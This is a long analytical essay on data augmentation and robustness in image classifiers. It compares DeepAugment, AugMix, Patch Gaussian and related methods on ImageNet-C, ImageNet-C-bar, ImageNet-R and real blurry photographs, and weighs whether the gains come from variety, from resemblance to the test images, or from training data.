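A simple calculation gives a more exact comparison. AugMix leaves 58.9/63.9, or 92.2%, of the original errors in place, and DeepAugment leaves 57.8/63.9, or 90.5%. If the two act independently, so that AugMix is equally likely to correct a mistake whether or not DeepAugment also corrects it, the combination should leave

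0.922 × 0.905 × 63.9% = 53.3%

The measured error is 53.2%. The same calculation for ImageNet-C predicts an mCE of 51.4, a little better than the actual 53.6, so there the two methods overlap somewhat. The individual corruption errors show where:

| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 67 | 49 | 46 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 60 | 48 | 43 |
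| Motion blur | 78 | 59 | 65 | 50 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 64 | 76 | 61 |
| Contrast | 71 | 57 | 61 | 48 |

On noise and pixelation, DeepAugment accounts for most of the improvement and AugMix adds only a few points. The reverse is true on zoom blur. On motion blur and contrast, the two together do considerably better than either alone.

The gains from AugMix and DeepAugment add up almost perfectly, but those from DeepAugment's own two parts don't. Copies from EDSR alone lower the error on renditions by 3.6 points and copies from CAE alone by 5.4, yet the two together lower it by only 6.1, about two thirds of the sum. This makes it less likely that more augmentation of any kind simply keeps helping, and more likely that AugMix and DeepAugment correct different errors. The totals can't prove this, because a combination may correct some renditions that neither method corrects alone and cause errors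 on others. Comparing the classifiers' answers picture by picture would settle the question.

### Blurry photographs and real cameras

The pictures in ImageNet-R are real, but art and toys are a long way from damaged photographs. To find out whether ImageNet-C's programs are a fair imitation of real damage, Hendrycks and colleagues collected a test set called Real Blurry Images. It has 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, which they found by searching Flickr for the name of each class plus the word "blurry". They compared the errors on these photographs with the average error on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur:

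| Network and training | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 61% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 58% | 54.3% |

Every augmentation here that helps with synthetic blur also helps with real blur, and the augmentations rank in nearly the same order on both. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their figures fit this conclusion well for the direction of an augmentation's effect.

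The size of the gains carries over much less well. DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7.0 on real blur, which is 35% of the gain. DeepAugment alone keeps 45% of its gain and AugMix 39%. The larger ResNet-152, trained without special augmentation, keeps 63%. It does about as well on real blur as ResNet-50 with DeepAugment, although it is 3 points worse on synthetic blur. Part of what the augmented classifiers learn probably applies only to artificial blur, so ImageNet-C somewhat overstates the benefit of augmentation relative to other ways of improving a network.

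The test set is also small, with only 1,000 photographs, so each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. DeepAugment's lead of 0.2 points over AugMix amounts to two photographs, but the 7.0-point gain from the combination is large enough to take seriously.

Later work has compared synthetic and real damage on a larger scale, with mixed results. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It compares their scores under medium-strength synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real adverse conditions such as fog and darkness. The two sets of scores are very strongly correlated, which supports using synthetic tests to rank models. But some networks are better than others at everything, and that alone would produce a correlation, so the result doesn't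 show that a gain from augmentation on synthetic corruptions will reappear on real ones.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested that more directly. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, varying the shutter speed, aperture, sensor sensitivity and room lighting. They then fine-tuned ResNet-50 (continued training the already trained network) on a small set of ImageNet pictures. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to basic colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered accuracy on the camera photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%.

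Taori and colleagues would expect this pattern, but a second experiment in the same paper gave the opposite result. Baek and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 released by Hendrycks's group, which was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix throughout. It scored 61.4% on the photographs with manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Their table also lists the augmented network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled pictures as the standard ImageNet training set. If the table is right, augmentation may explain only part of the gain. The listing could be a mistake, though, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat pretraining and augmentation as separate experiments for ResNet-50. Neither result is decisive, because fine-tuning on a small set is a weak test of augmentation and the released network may have had extra pretraining.

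### Trained and untrained image networks

The argument from variety doesn't depend on what EDSR and CAE learned in their original training. Any source of sufficiently varied distortions should do. In their ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the clean photographs plus copies from different networks:

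| Source of the copies | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap in points | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 | 76.7 |
| EDSR | 7.9% | 60.3% | 52.4 | 64.0 |
| CAE | 7.6% | 58.5% | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| EDSR and CAE | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 | 60.4 |
| Noise2Net | 7.2% | 57.6% | 50.4 | not given |
| All three | 7.4% | 56.0% | 48.6 | not given |

The table gives a corrected gap for EDSR of 52.4, which is 60.3 minus 7.9. Both the 2020 and 2021 versions of the paper print 55.1. The printed gap could be right and the error on renditions wrong, in which case the error would be 63.0% and EDSR's copies would hardly help with renditions. A mistake in the gap seems more likely, since the gap is only a subtraction and EDSR's copies clearly help on ImageNet-C.

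Noise2Net, whose weights are random, does about as well on renditions as the two trained networks together. The difference is 0.2 points, or about 60 of 30,000 pictures. Random filters contain no information about paintings, toys or even photographs, so this result is hard to explain unless distortion itself is useful, which makes it good evidence for the variety view.

It doesn't quite show that trained features are useless, because Noise2Net also has the advantage of new copies for every batch. Testing EDSR's layout with random weights, and Noise2Net with copies saved in advance, would separate that advantage from the effect of trained features. The last row of the table doesn't settle the question either. Adding the EDSR and CAE copies to Noise2Net lowers the error by another 1.6 points, but this could be because the trained networks contribute something that random filters can't or because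 they supply another kind of distortion. There are no Noise2Net figures for corruptions.

EDSR and CAE also rank differently on the two tests, with CAE's copies better for renditions and EDSR's better for corruptions. EDSR's advantage on corruptions comes mostly from pixelation (a corruption error of 46, against 63 for CAE) and JPEG compression (67 against 78). A network's original task is at best an unreliable guide to which distortions its copies will help with. EDSR was designed to restore detail to small pictures, and its copies help a great deal with pixelation, which removes such detail. But CAE is a compression network, and its copies don't help with JPEG compression, since ResNet-50's corruption error there is 77 without them.

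### Other differences between the training runs

DeepAugment triples the size of the training set, but its gains don't come from longer training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust classifiers, that an ordinary ResNet-50 trains for 90 epochs, while one with DeepAugment trains for 30 epochs on the tripled set. Both process about 115 million pictures in total. The DeepAugment network trains on each clean photograph only 30 times, compared with 90 for the ordinary one, and still makes fewer errors on clean photographs.

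AugMix, by contrast, trains for longer, at 180 epochs, and uses an additional loss. This makes DeepAugment's narrow lead over AugMix more impressive, because DeepAugment takes less training. It also makes the gain from combining them harder to interpret, since some of what AugMix adds to DeepAugment might come from the additional loss or a longer schedule rather than from a new kind of image.

More copies of each photograph don't necessarily bring a larger gain on renditions. CAE alone, with one fixed copy of each photograph, achieves 5.4 of DeepAugment's 6.1 points, while AugMix makes hundreds of different copies and gains 5.0. A closer control would train the classifier for the same 30 epochs with two saved copies of every photograph, altered by simple hand-designed distortions. Without that control, it is unclear how much of DeepAugment's benefit depends on its unusual distortions and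 how much would come from any two altered copies.

### Repetitions on other networks

Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 for most of their experiments, but also trained a larger convolutional network, ResNeXt-101, with 88 million weights. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered its error on renditions from 57.5% to 47.9% and its mCE from 66.7 to 44.5. These gains of 9.6 and 22.2 points are nearly as large as ResNet-50's, so the augmentation still helps a bigger network. On ImageNet-C, the augmented ResNeXt-101 did better than the same network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures, though the pretraining helped far more on renditions.

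Mao and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with the individual methods and also tested the original developers' networks. Converted to error rates, their figures for renditions are:

| Augmentation | Developers' network, renditions | Retrained network, renditions | Retrained network, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 57.2% | 60.3 |
| AugMix | 59.0% | 56.7% | 64.1 |
| Style transfer | 58.6% | 57.7% | 67.7 |

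DeepAugment's results hold up well, and it still leads on corruptions, but it no longer leads on renditions. There, the retrained AugMix network is 0.5 points better than the retrained DeepAugment network, and all three methods are within one point of each other. The choice of method therefore seems to matter much less for renditions than using one of them at all.

Results from the same retrained networks help explain the disagreement with Taori and colleagues. The networks trained with DeepAugment, AugMix and style transfer differ considerably in accuracy on corruptions, but all three are about 12 points less accurate on the ordinary-looking new photographs by Recht and colleagues than on the original ImageNet photographs. Taori and colleagues could therefore be right about that shift and wrong to generalise from it to renditions. Likewise, success on renditions and blur is weak evidence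 of robustness to other kinds of shift. For example, augmentation helped little on the storefront and clothing tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The results are more mixed for a smaller network. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 50 epochs. DeepAugment lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 69.4% to 56.7%, more than any of the other four augmentations did. It also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 69.5% to 65.1%, a drop that did not occur with ResNet-50. AugMix did not change the error on corrupted images, possibly because 50 epochs are too few for it. Yoo and Yoon ran this experiment only once.

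DeepAugment can increase error on very small pictures. Yoo and Yoon also used CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. Average error on its corrupted version was 59.1% with ordinary training, 42.6% with AugMix and 62.3% with DeepAugment. Combining the two methods gave 43.5%, so their gains do not always add up as they nearly did on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment also did worse than ordinary training on three other convolutional networks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that "consistently improves robustness" to corruption, but DeepAugment did not improve it here. The size of the pictures may be the reason, and Siedel and colleagues enlarge small pictures before they apply DeepAugment.

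Yoo and Yoon offer a theory that would explain both the successes and the failure. Suppose an augmentation sometimes produces copies very close to the original picture, in every direction up to some distance γ. A network that classifies all these copies correctly should also tolerate small changes to its own weights. In the usual terms, training has reached a flat minimum. With high probability, its error then obeys a bound of the form

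error on new pictures < error on augmented training pictures + ½ · Div(D, T) + C

Here D and T are the distributions of the training pictures and the new ones, Div measures how much they differ, and C shrinks as γ grows. The bound applies to any shift, so it gives the variety view some theoretical support. But a larger γ does not change Div, and for a shift as large as the one from photographs to embroidery, Div could be so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

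The measurements only partly fit the theory. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix's copies were within a small distance of the original, compared with 0.01% of DeepAugment's, which is consistent with DeepAugment's failure on that dataset. On ImageNet, the shares were almost the same, 3.2% for AugMix and 3.1% for DeepAugment, but DeepAugment lowered ResNet-18's error on corrupted images by 12.7 points and AugMix lowered it by 0.03. Nearby copies may be necessary for a gain, but their share doesn't determine its size.

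All these networks are convolutional. Much of the field has since moved to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let each layer combine information from all of them. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports an mCE of 45.5 for a large transformer, ViT L-16, well below the 53.6 of ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. The two networks differ in architecture, size and training, so the comparison shows that there are other ways to reach a low mCE, not that augmentation has stopped working. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) found that augmentation still worked on transformers. A form of style transfer with AugMix's additional loss was best for them, while AugMix and another set of simple image operations were best for ResNet-50. The additional loss raised many transformers' accuracy on corrupted pictures by close to 5% and had mixed effects on ResNet-50.

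In Mao and colleagues' tests, a transformer named RVT-S, trained on ImageNet alone, had an error of 52.2% on renditions and an mCE of 48.2. It did slightly better on renditions than ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, and clearly better on corruptions, without using either method. But their standard recipe for transformers already includes random image operations, colour changes, blanked-out patches and blends of different photographs, so varied distortion is part of ordinary training for these networks. They did not train any transformer with DeepAugment, and it remains unclear how much DeepAugment would add to such a recipe.

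## The case that the gains come from resemblance to the test images

AugMix's operations don't include blur, yet training with AugMix makes a classifier much better at recognising blurred pictures, possibly because AugMix produces blurred pictures anyway. It often averages a photograph with randomly shifted copies of itself, and the result looks as if the camera had moved.

The lighthouse row (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) shows how close the match can be. Shifting it one pixel right gives (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), and shifting it one pixel left gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0). Averaging both with the original gives (0.33, 0.60, 0.60, 0.33). A three-pixel motion blur gives the same row, because it replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours.

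Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained several networks, each on pictures altered with a single type of operation, and overlaid random versions of it as AugMix does. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but those trained with shifts, slants or rotations made far fewer errors on motion-blurred pictures than a network trained on clean pictures. Posterising, solarising and equalising (spreading out the brightness levels) brought no gain.

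Mintun and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps against a corruption when some of its outputs look like that corruption, even if training excludes the corruption itself. If so, ImageNet-C's rule against training on its 15 test corruptions does not ensure that the benchmark fairly measures robustness to unknown corruptions.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest copy

To test this more generally, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how alike two operations look. Comparing pixels would not work well, because two pictures with the same kind of noise can differ at every pixel. They compare activations instead. Let g(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer of a network trained without the augmentations in question. The effect of an operation t is the average change it causes:

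f(t) = average over pictures x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

Two operations are similar if they change the activations by similar amounts in similar directions. An augmentation method supplies many random operations, however, so its distance from a corruption could mean several things. Mintun and colleagues use the minimal sample distance, or MSD:

MSD = minimum over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here A is a large random sample of the method's operations, c runs over random versions of the corruption, and ‖…‖ is straight-line distance. MSD is small if even one sampled operation comes close to the typical effect of the corruption.

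Comparing the averages of the two distributions instead can be misleading. Suppose f were a single number, 0 for impulse noise and 10 for motion blur. A method that applies noise to 1% of pictures and blur to the other 99% would have an average of 9.9, which seems far from noise, even though its MSD from noise would be 0.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of these two corruptions and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew in proportion, but the error stayed low until almost no noise was left. They expected this, because networks can often memorise rare examples. A method can therefore prepare a classifier for many different corruptions even if its augmentations, on average, resemble none of them.

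### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

The main experiment uses nine of AugMix's operations, five that change geometry and four that change colour. Including or excluding each one gives 2⁹ = 512 possible schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each scheme and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C. They also computed each scheme's MSD from every corruption, using up to 100,000 sampled operations and averaging over 100 images.

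They then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the closer a scheme is to a corruption, the lower its error on that corruption, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Kind of corruption | Rank correlation between MSD and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, frosted glass 0.69 |
| Weather | fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
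| Digital | elastic stretching 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG compression 0.33 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it fails for brightness because brightness is a single property that already varies a lot between pictures, so the activations may represent it poorly. Nearly all the schemes also have errors between about 6% and 7.5% on brightened pictures, which leaves little variation for MSD to predict.

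The variety view could explain part of these correlations, since a scheme with more operations is more varied and its nearest sample also tends to be closer to any given corruption. Two further results are harder to explain by variety. Solarising brings a scheme closer to impulse noise, since both put bright pixels into the picture, and lowers the error on that noise, but has little effect on the distance to motion blur. Sideways shifts bring a scheme closer to motion blur and lower the error on it, but have little effect on the distance to impulse noise.

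In the other experiment, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 of AugMix's random operations, sorted them by distance from the test corruptions, and trained networks on small fixed subsets. Training on about 1,000 randomly chosen operations worked as well as the full method, which normally produces about 5 million. About 100 of the closest operations were enough to beat the full method, but only by around one point. Training on the farthest operations lowered accuracy by about five points. All of these operations came from AugMix, so the choice of operations matters as well as the number.

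### Evidence from other sets of corruptions

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison on full-size ImageNet photographs in *PRIME*. Their method mixes chains of operations as AugMix does, but draws the operations from three broad families: random filters, smooth warps and random colour mappings. With each method, they made 100 augmented copies of each of 1,000 photographs, then measured the distance between activations for each of the photograph's 75 corrupted versions and its nearest copy. The average distance was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME, compared with 0.0254 for the untouched photographs. PRIME also had the better mCE, 57.5 against AugMix's 65.3, although it didn't use AugMix's additional loss.

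Each family of transformations, used alone, helps on the test images that its outputs resemble. On 100 ImageNet classes, random colour mappings raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 67.4%, even though Modas and colleagues added no noise in training. Warps raised it only to 30.1%, but they did better than colour mappings on blur. Modas and colleagues show that mixing a recoloured copy with the original can produce noise-like grain, and that mixing in a warped copy can produce something like zoom blur. They give the same explanation for AugMix's strength on blur, and it also fits AugMix's advantage over DeepAugment on motion and zoom blur. But PRIME's copies are both more varied than AugMix's and more like the test images, so its better score could come from either variety or resemblance.

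*Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) also supports this explanation, although it did not begin with augmentation methods. It measured, for 40 corruptions, how far training on one helps with another. If training on corruption A brings 40% of the gain on B that training on B itself would bring, and the reverse figure is 60%, the pair's overlap score is 0.5. The scores divided the corruptions into six groups, most of them familiar kinds such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Laugros and colleagues then tested 21 networks on all 40 corruptions. Robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they were in the same group and 0.10 when they were in different groups, so a network's robustness to one kind of distortion predicts very little about its robustness to another.

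### Patch Gaussian, a narrow method

If resemblance matters, a method whose outputs all look much alike should do well on corruptions that resemble those outputs and gain little on others. Patch Gaussian is one such method. Lopes, Yin and colleagues designed it as a compromise between noise and Cutout in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019). In their tests, noise over the whole picture made a network more robust to noise but often less accurate on clean pictures, and Cutout tended to do the reverse. Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. If the square covers the middle of the lighthouse row and the two noise values are 0.1 and −0.3, the row becomes (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2). A very large square amounts to ordinary Gaussian noise, and very strong noise in a small square hides everything there, much as Cutout does.

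Lopes and colleagues chose the size of the square and the strength of the noise by testing networks on Gaussian noise, while requiring a minimum accuracy on clean pictures. They wanted to avoid tuning the method to the whole corruption benchmark, but Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, so the procedure still favours settings that suit part of the test.

The Patch Gaussian paper also reports whether the gains extended beyond noise. On 12 corruptions applied without the JPEG compression of the released ImageNet-C files, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's average relative error by 12.8%, but by only 3.1% without the noise corruptions. On the released files the gain was more even, with mean corruption error (mCE) falling from 75.3 to 71.4 overall and from 76.3 to 73.6 without noise. Some of this wider gain may also come from resemblance to the test images, because Mintun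 and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian is close to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so looks grainy.

### ImageNet-C-bar, a test with unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They began with 30 new corruptions based on image filters and noise patterns available online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions and effects that hide part of the picture, and all of them left the picture recognisable to people.

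Picking the most distant corruptions could have made the new test harder, because the most distorted pictures would probably also be the most unusual. To prevent this, Mintun and colleagues assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each, all with an average error within 1% of ImageNet-C's for an ordinarily trained network. For each candidate, they measured how far its corruptions were from their nearest counterparts in ImageNet-C. Here they did compare averages, because both sides were single corruptions. They kept the ten corruptions that added most to this distance. They fixed the procedure before looking at any results for augmentation methods, so they did not choose corruptions because DeepAugment or AugMix failed on them.

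The table gives ResNet-50's average error on both sets. The last column is the gain over ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar as a share of the gain on ImageNet-C:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
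| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every augmentation loses part of its gain on the new set. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new set Patch Gaussian is barely better than ordinary training and AugMix is 4.2 points ahead of it.

ImageNet-C-bar does not seem to be harder than ImageNet-C in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation and found no consistent change in error between the two sets. A small vision transformer, for instance, had errors of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar, so the augmented ResNet-50s had room to do better.

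The loss for style transfer is harder to attribute to resemblance, because stylised pictures don't look much like any corruption in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that style transfer mostly helps with corruptions of fine detail, and that the new set has fewer of these. The second test was still in use in 2025, when Siedel and colleagues used the CIFAR versions of both sets and a similar pair for another small-picture dataset.

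### How uneven the gains are

The averages conceal large differences between the ten corruptions:

| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 67.4% | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Blue noise sample | 68.6% | 43.2% | 41.7% | 34.9% |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 76.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 32.4% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 39.2% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
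| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.8% | 37.2% | 35.2% |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.4% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Sparkles | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 72.2% | 73.3% | 67.9% |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 49.8% |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error on single-frequency noise, a regular striped pattern, by 31 points, but they lower it by only about 2 on inverse sparkles and don't help on sparkles or checkerboard. If varied distortions taught a network to depend less on fragile detail in general, one would expect the improvement to be more even across distortions.

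Two corruptions, single-frequency noise and the blue noise sample, account for 82% of DeepAugment's total gain on the new set. The blue noise sample may not belong in that set. Mintun and colleagues say that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, and that its large measured distance may be a failure of their measure. Without single-frequency noise, AugMix would have an average error of 50.8% and DeepAugment 51.1%, so the order of the two methods depends on a single corruption. It would still be unfair to judge DeepAugment after removing its best result.

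### Whether resemblance explains DeepAugment's results

DeepAugment leads AugMix by 2.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.4 on ImageNet-C-bar, a drop of nearly half. Both methods keep about the same share of their own gains, so there is no sign that DeepAugment depends more on resemblance to the test images than AugMix does.

The remaining 1.4-point lead is not very secure. Mintun and colleagues trained their AugMix network five times with their own settings, but for DeepAugment they used the single network that Hendrycks and colleagues had released, which was trained on a different schedule. Some of the lead could come from the schedule.

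They also didn't compute DeepAugment's MSD, so nobody has shown that its copies are close to the corruptions on which it does well. The measure requires applying each of thousands of random operations to many pictures, and DeepAugment's saved copies are too few for that. Running 100,000 disturbed versions of EDSR on 100 pictures each would take ten million passes, about eight times as many as it took to copy the ImageNet training set. This might be feasible on small pictures.

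The closest thing to a test of this view is a proof in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced AdversarialAugment. The proof shows that an idealised DeepAugment would learn to handle the test corruptions, given enough data, if two conditions hold. The perturbed networks must be able to produce every corruption in the test, and the distortions must never change an image's correct label. The first condition, called corruption coverage, is close to the resemblance view. The proof gives no guarantee for corruptions that the networks can't produce.

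Calian and colleagues then checked how far EDSR and CAE meet this condition. For 640 pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they searched for changes to each network's weights that would turn the clean image into the corrupted one. The average similarity between the network's output and the corrupted image was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE, where 1 means identical. Both networks could imitate most of the 15 corruptions well, but not brightness and snow.

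This shows what the two networks can produce when a computer searches for the right weights, but DeepAugment's random disturbances may rarely or never produce those weights. Snow also fits the resemblance view poorly. DeepAugment's networks imitate it badly, yet DeepAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C's snow from 32.5% to 44.2%, according to Modas and colleagues' figures. The comparison is loose, since the search used small pictures and DeepAugment also distorts activations, but it suggests that a close match isn't always necessary for a gain.

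However, resemblance could explain DeepAugment's best result on the supposedly unfamiliar set. Calian and colleagues noticed grid-like artefacts in images from a perturbed CAE, which they attribute to the way its decoder enlarges the image. If DeepAugment's copies have similar artefacts, the classifier may have trained on regular patterns somewhat like single-frequency noise. This would be easy to check by looking at the copies closest to that corruption.

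DeepAugment had no advantage to explain in Yoo and Yoon's tests on very small images. It did worse than ordinary training, including on the CIFAR versions of the new set.

### Why breadth still helps

Mintun and colleagues find that augmentation can still help against unknown corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment both do better than ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar, and the methods that keep most of their gains are those with a broad range of outputs. Their explanation is that a broad method resembles more kinds of corruption, so it is more likely to resemble a new one. Breadth also does little harm, because a network needs only a small share of the augmented examples to be relevant. Adding many unhelpful operations to a scheme raises the error much less than adding a few helpful ones lowers it.

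This brings the resemblance view quite close to the variety view, since both are reasons to use a wide mixture of distortions. But only the variety view implies much improvement on corruptions unlike any in the mixture. The results for sparkles and checkerboard favour the resemblance view, and the gain on snow is some evidence for the variety view.

Mintun and colleagues also use resemblance to explain why Hendrycks's group and Taori's group disagreed about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs. The two groups used different real and synthetic test sets, and the gains may carry over only to photographs that look like the synthetic corruptions, such as blurry ones.

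Neither group's results on renditions have had a comparable test, because MSD depends on the difference between a picture before and after an operation, and an embroidery of a lighthouse has no unaltered version. The evidence on renditions is therefore indirect. Laugros and colleagues built corruption tests with three corruptions from each of their six groups, and compared networks' scores on them with the accuracy the same networks lost on ImageNet-R. The average correlation was 0.707, compared with 0.565 for ImageNet-C, whose selection of corruptions is less balanced. Networks that cope with many kinds of distortion thus tend to cope better with renditions, as expected under both views. However, ImageNet-C was the better predictor for the new ImageNet photographs by Recht and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785.

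Mintun and colleagues recommend that anyone developing an augmentation method treat corruptions like any other data and hold some out for a final test. ImageNet-C has only 15 main types of corruption, and its four extra ones for tuning look too much like the main ones to be used as the held-out set. A second set of corruptions has to look different from the first.

Even a second set of this kind may be familiar to classifiers trained on pictures from the web, so Li and colleagues designed LAION-C with six highly artificial distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with overlapping shapes. LAION-C is about 70 from a large web collection on a standard measure of distance between image collections, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Models that score almost equally well on ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C, as one would expect if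 familiarity had raised many of the older scores. However, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on these distortions, so models can sometimes do well without training pictures that look much like the test images.

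## The case that training data matters more than augmentation

Every augmentation method starts from photographs already in the training set. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice of those photographs matters more than how they are augmented, at least for natural shifts. A natural shift is a change to a test set of unmodified pictures, as opposed to pictures that a program has blurred or recoloured. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, including networks trained with noise, style transfer, AugMix and adversarial training, under 213 conditions. Most of these methods added little or no robustness to natural shifts once they adjusted for each network's accuracy on the standard test set. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, which helped in several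 cases but not all.

### Accuracy beyond what the ordinary test predicts

Suppose one classifier gets 80% of ordinary photographs right and 75% of shifted ones, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second does better on both, but its lead shrinks from ten points to one on the shifted photographs. Taori and colleagues use this example to show why accuracy on shifted photographs alone is not a good measure of robustness. To judge either classifier, we also need to know how a typical classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score on shifted ones.

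This is easy to estimate for ImageNet classifiers because their results follow a regular pattern. Taori and colleagues plotted 78 standard networks, trained only on ImageNet and without any method for robustness. A straight line fits the points almost perfectly on the new ImageNet photographs by Recht and colleagues (r² rounds to 1.00), and a little less closely on three other natural test sets (r² between 0.83 and 0.95).

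The line gives a baseline β, the shifted accuracy one would expect from a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above it:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of classifier f on the ordinary test and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. Before fitting the line, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), because this brings the points closer to a straight line. The logit also stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain.

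A method can raise ρ simply by damaging ordinary accuracy, since that lowers the baseline. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a network f′ that uses the method with the same network f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method should make both numbers positive. On the photographs collected by Recht and colleagues, nearly all the accurate networks with the highest ρ had trained on extra data, but their advantage was small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from Google had −0.23. So on this shift, extra data gained a point or two at best, even with hundreds of times as many pictures.

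### DeepAugment on the same measure

The figures from Hendrycks and colleagues are enough for a rough version of this calculation on renditions. ResNet-50 gets 92.1% of the ordinary photographs and 36.1% of ImageNet-R right, and the larger ResNet-152 gets 93.2% and 41.3%. A straight line through the two rises by 5.2 points for 1.1 points of ordinary accuracy, or about 4.7 points for each one. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has an ordinary accuracy of 92.0%, so the line predicts

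36.1 − 0.1 × 4.7 = 35.6%

on renditions. The network actually scores 46.8%, which is 11.2 points higher.

Taori and colleagues also give 11.2% as the effective robustness of DeepAugment with AugMix, but the match is a coincidence. Their appendix shows that this figure is for the larger ResNeXt-101, and that ResNet-50 gets 10.2%. Their baseline differs slightly because it comes from all the standard networks instead of two. The two-point line is also unreliable away from those two networks, and extending it to ResNeXt-101 would give an effective robustness of only 7.5 points.

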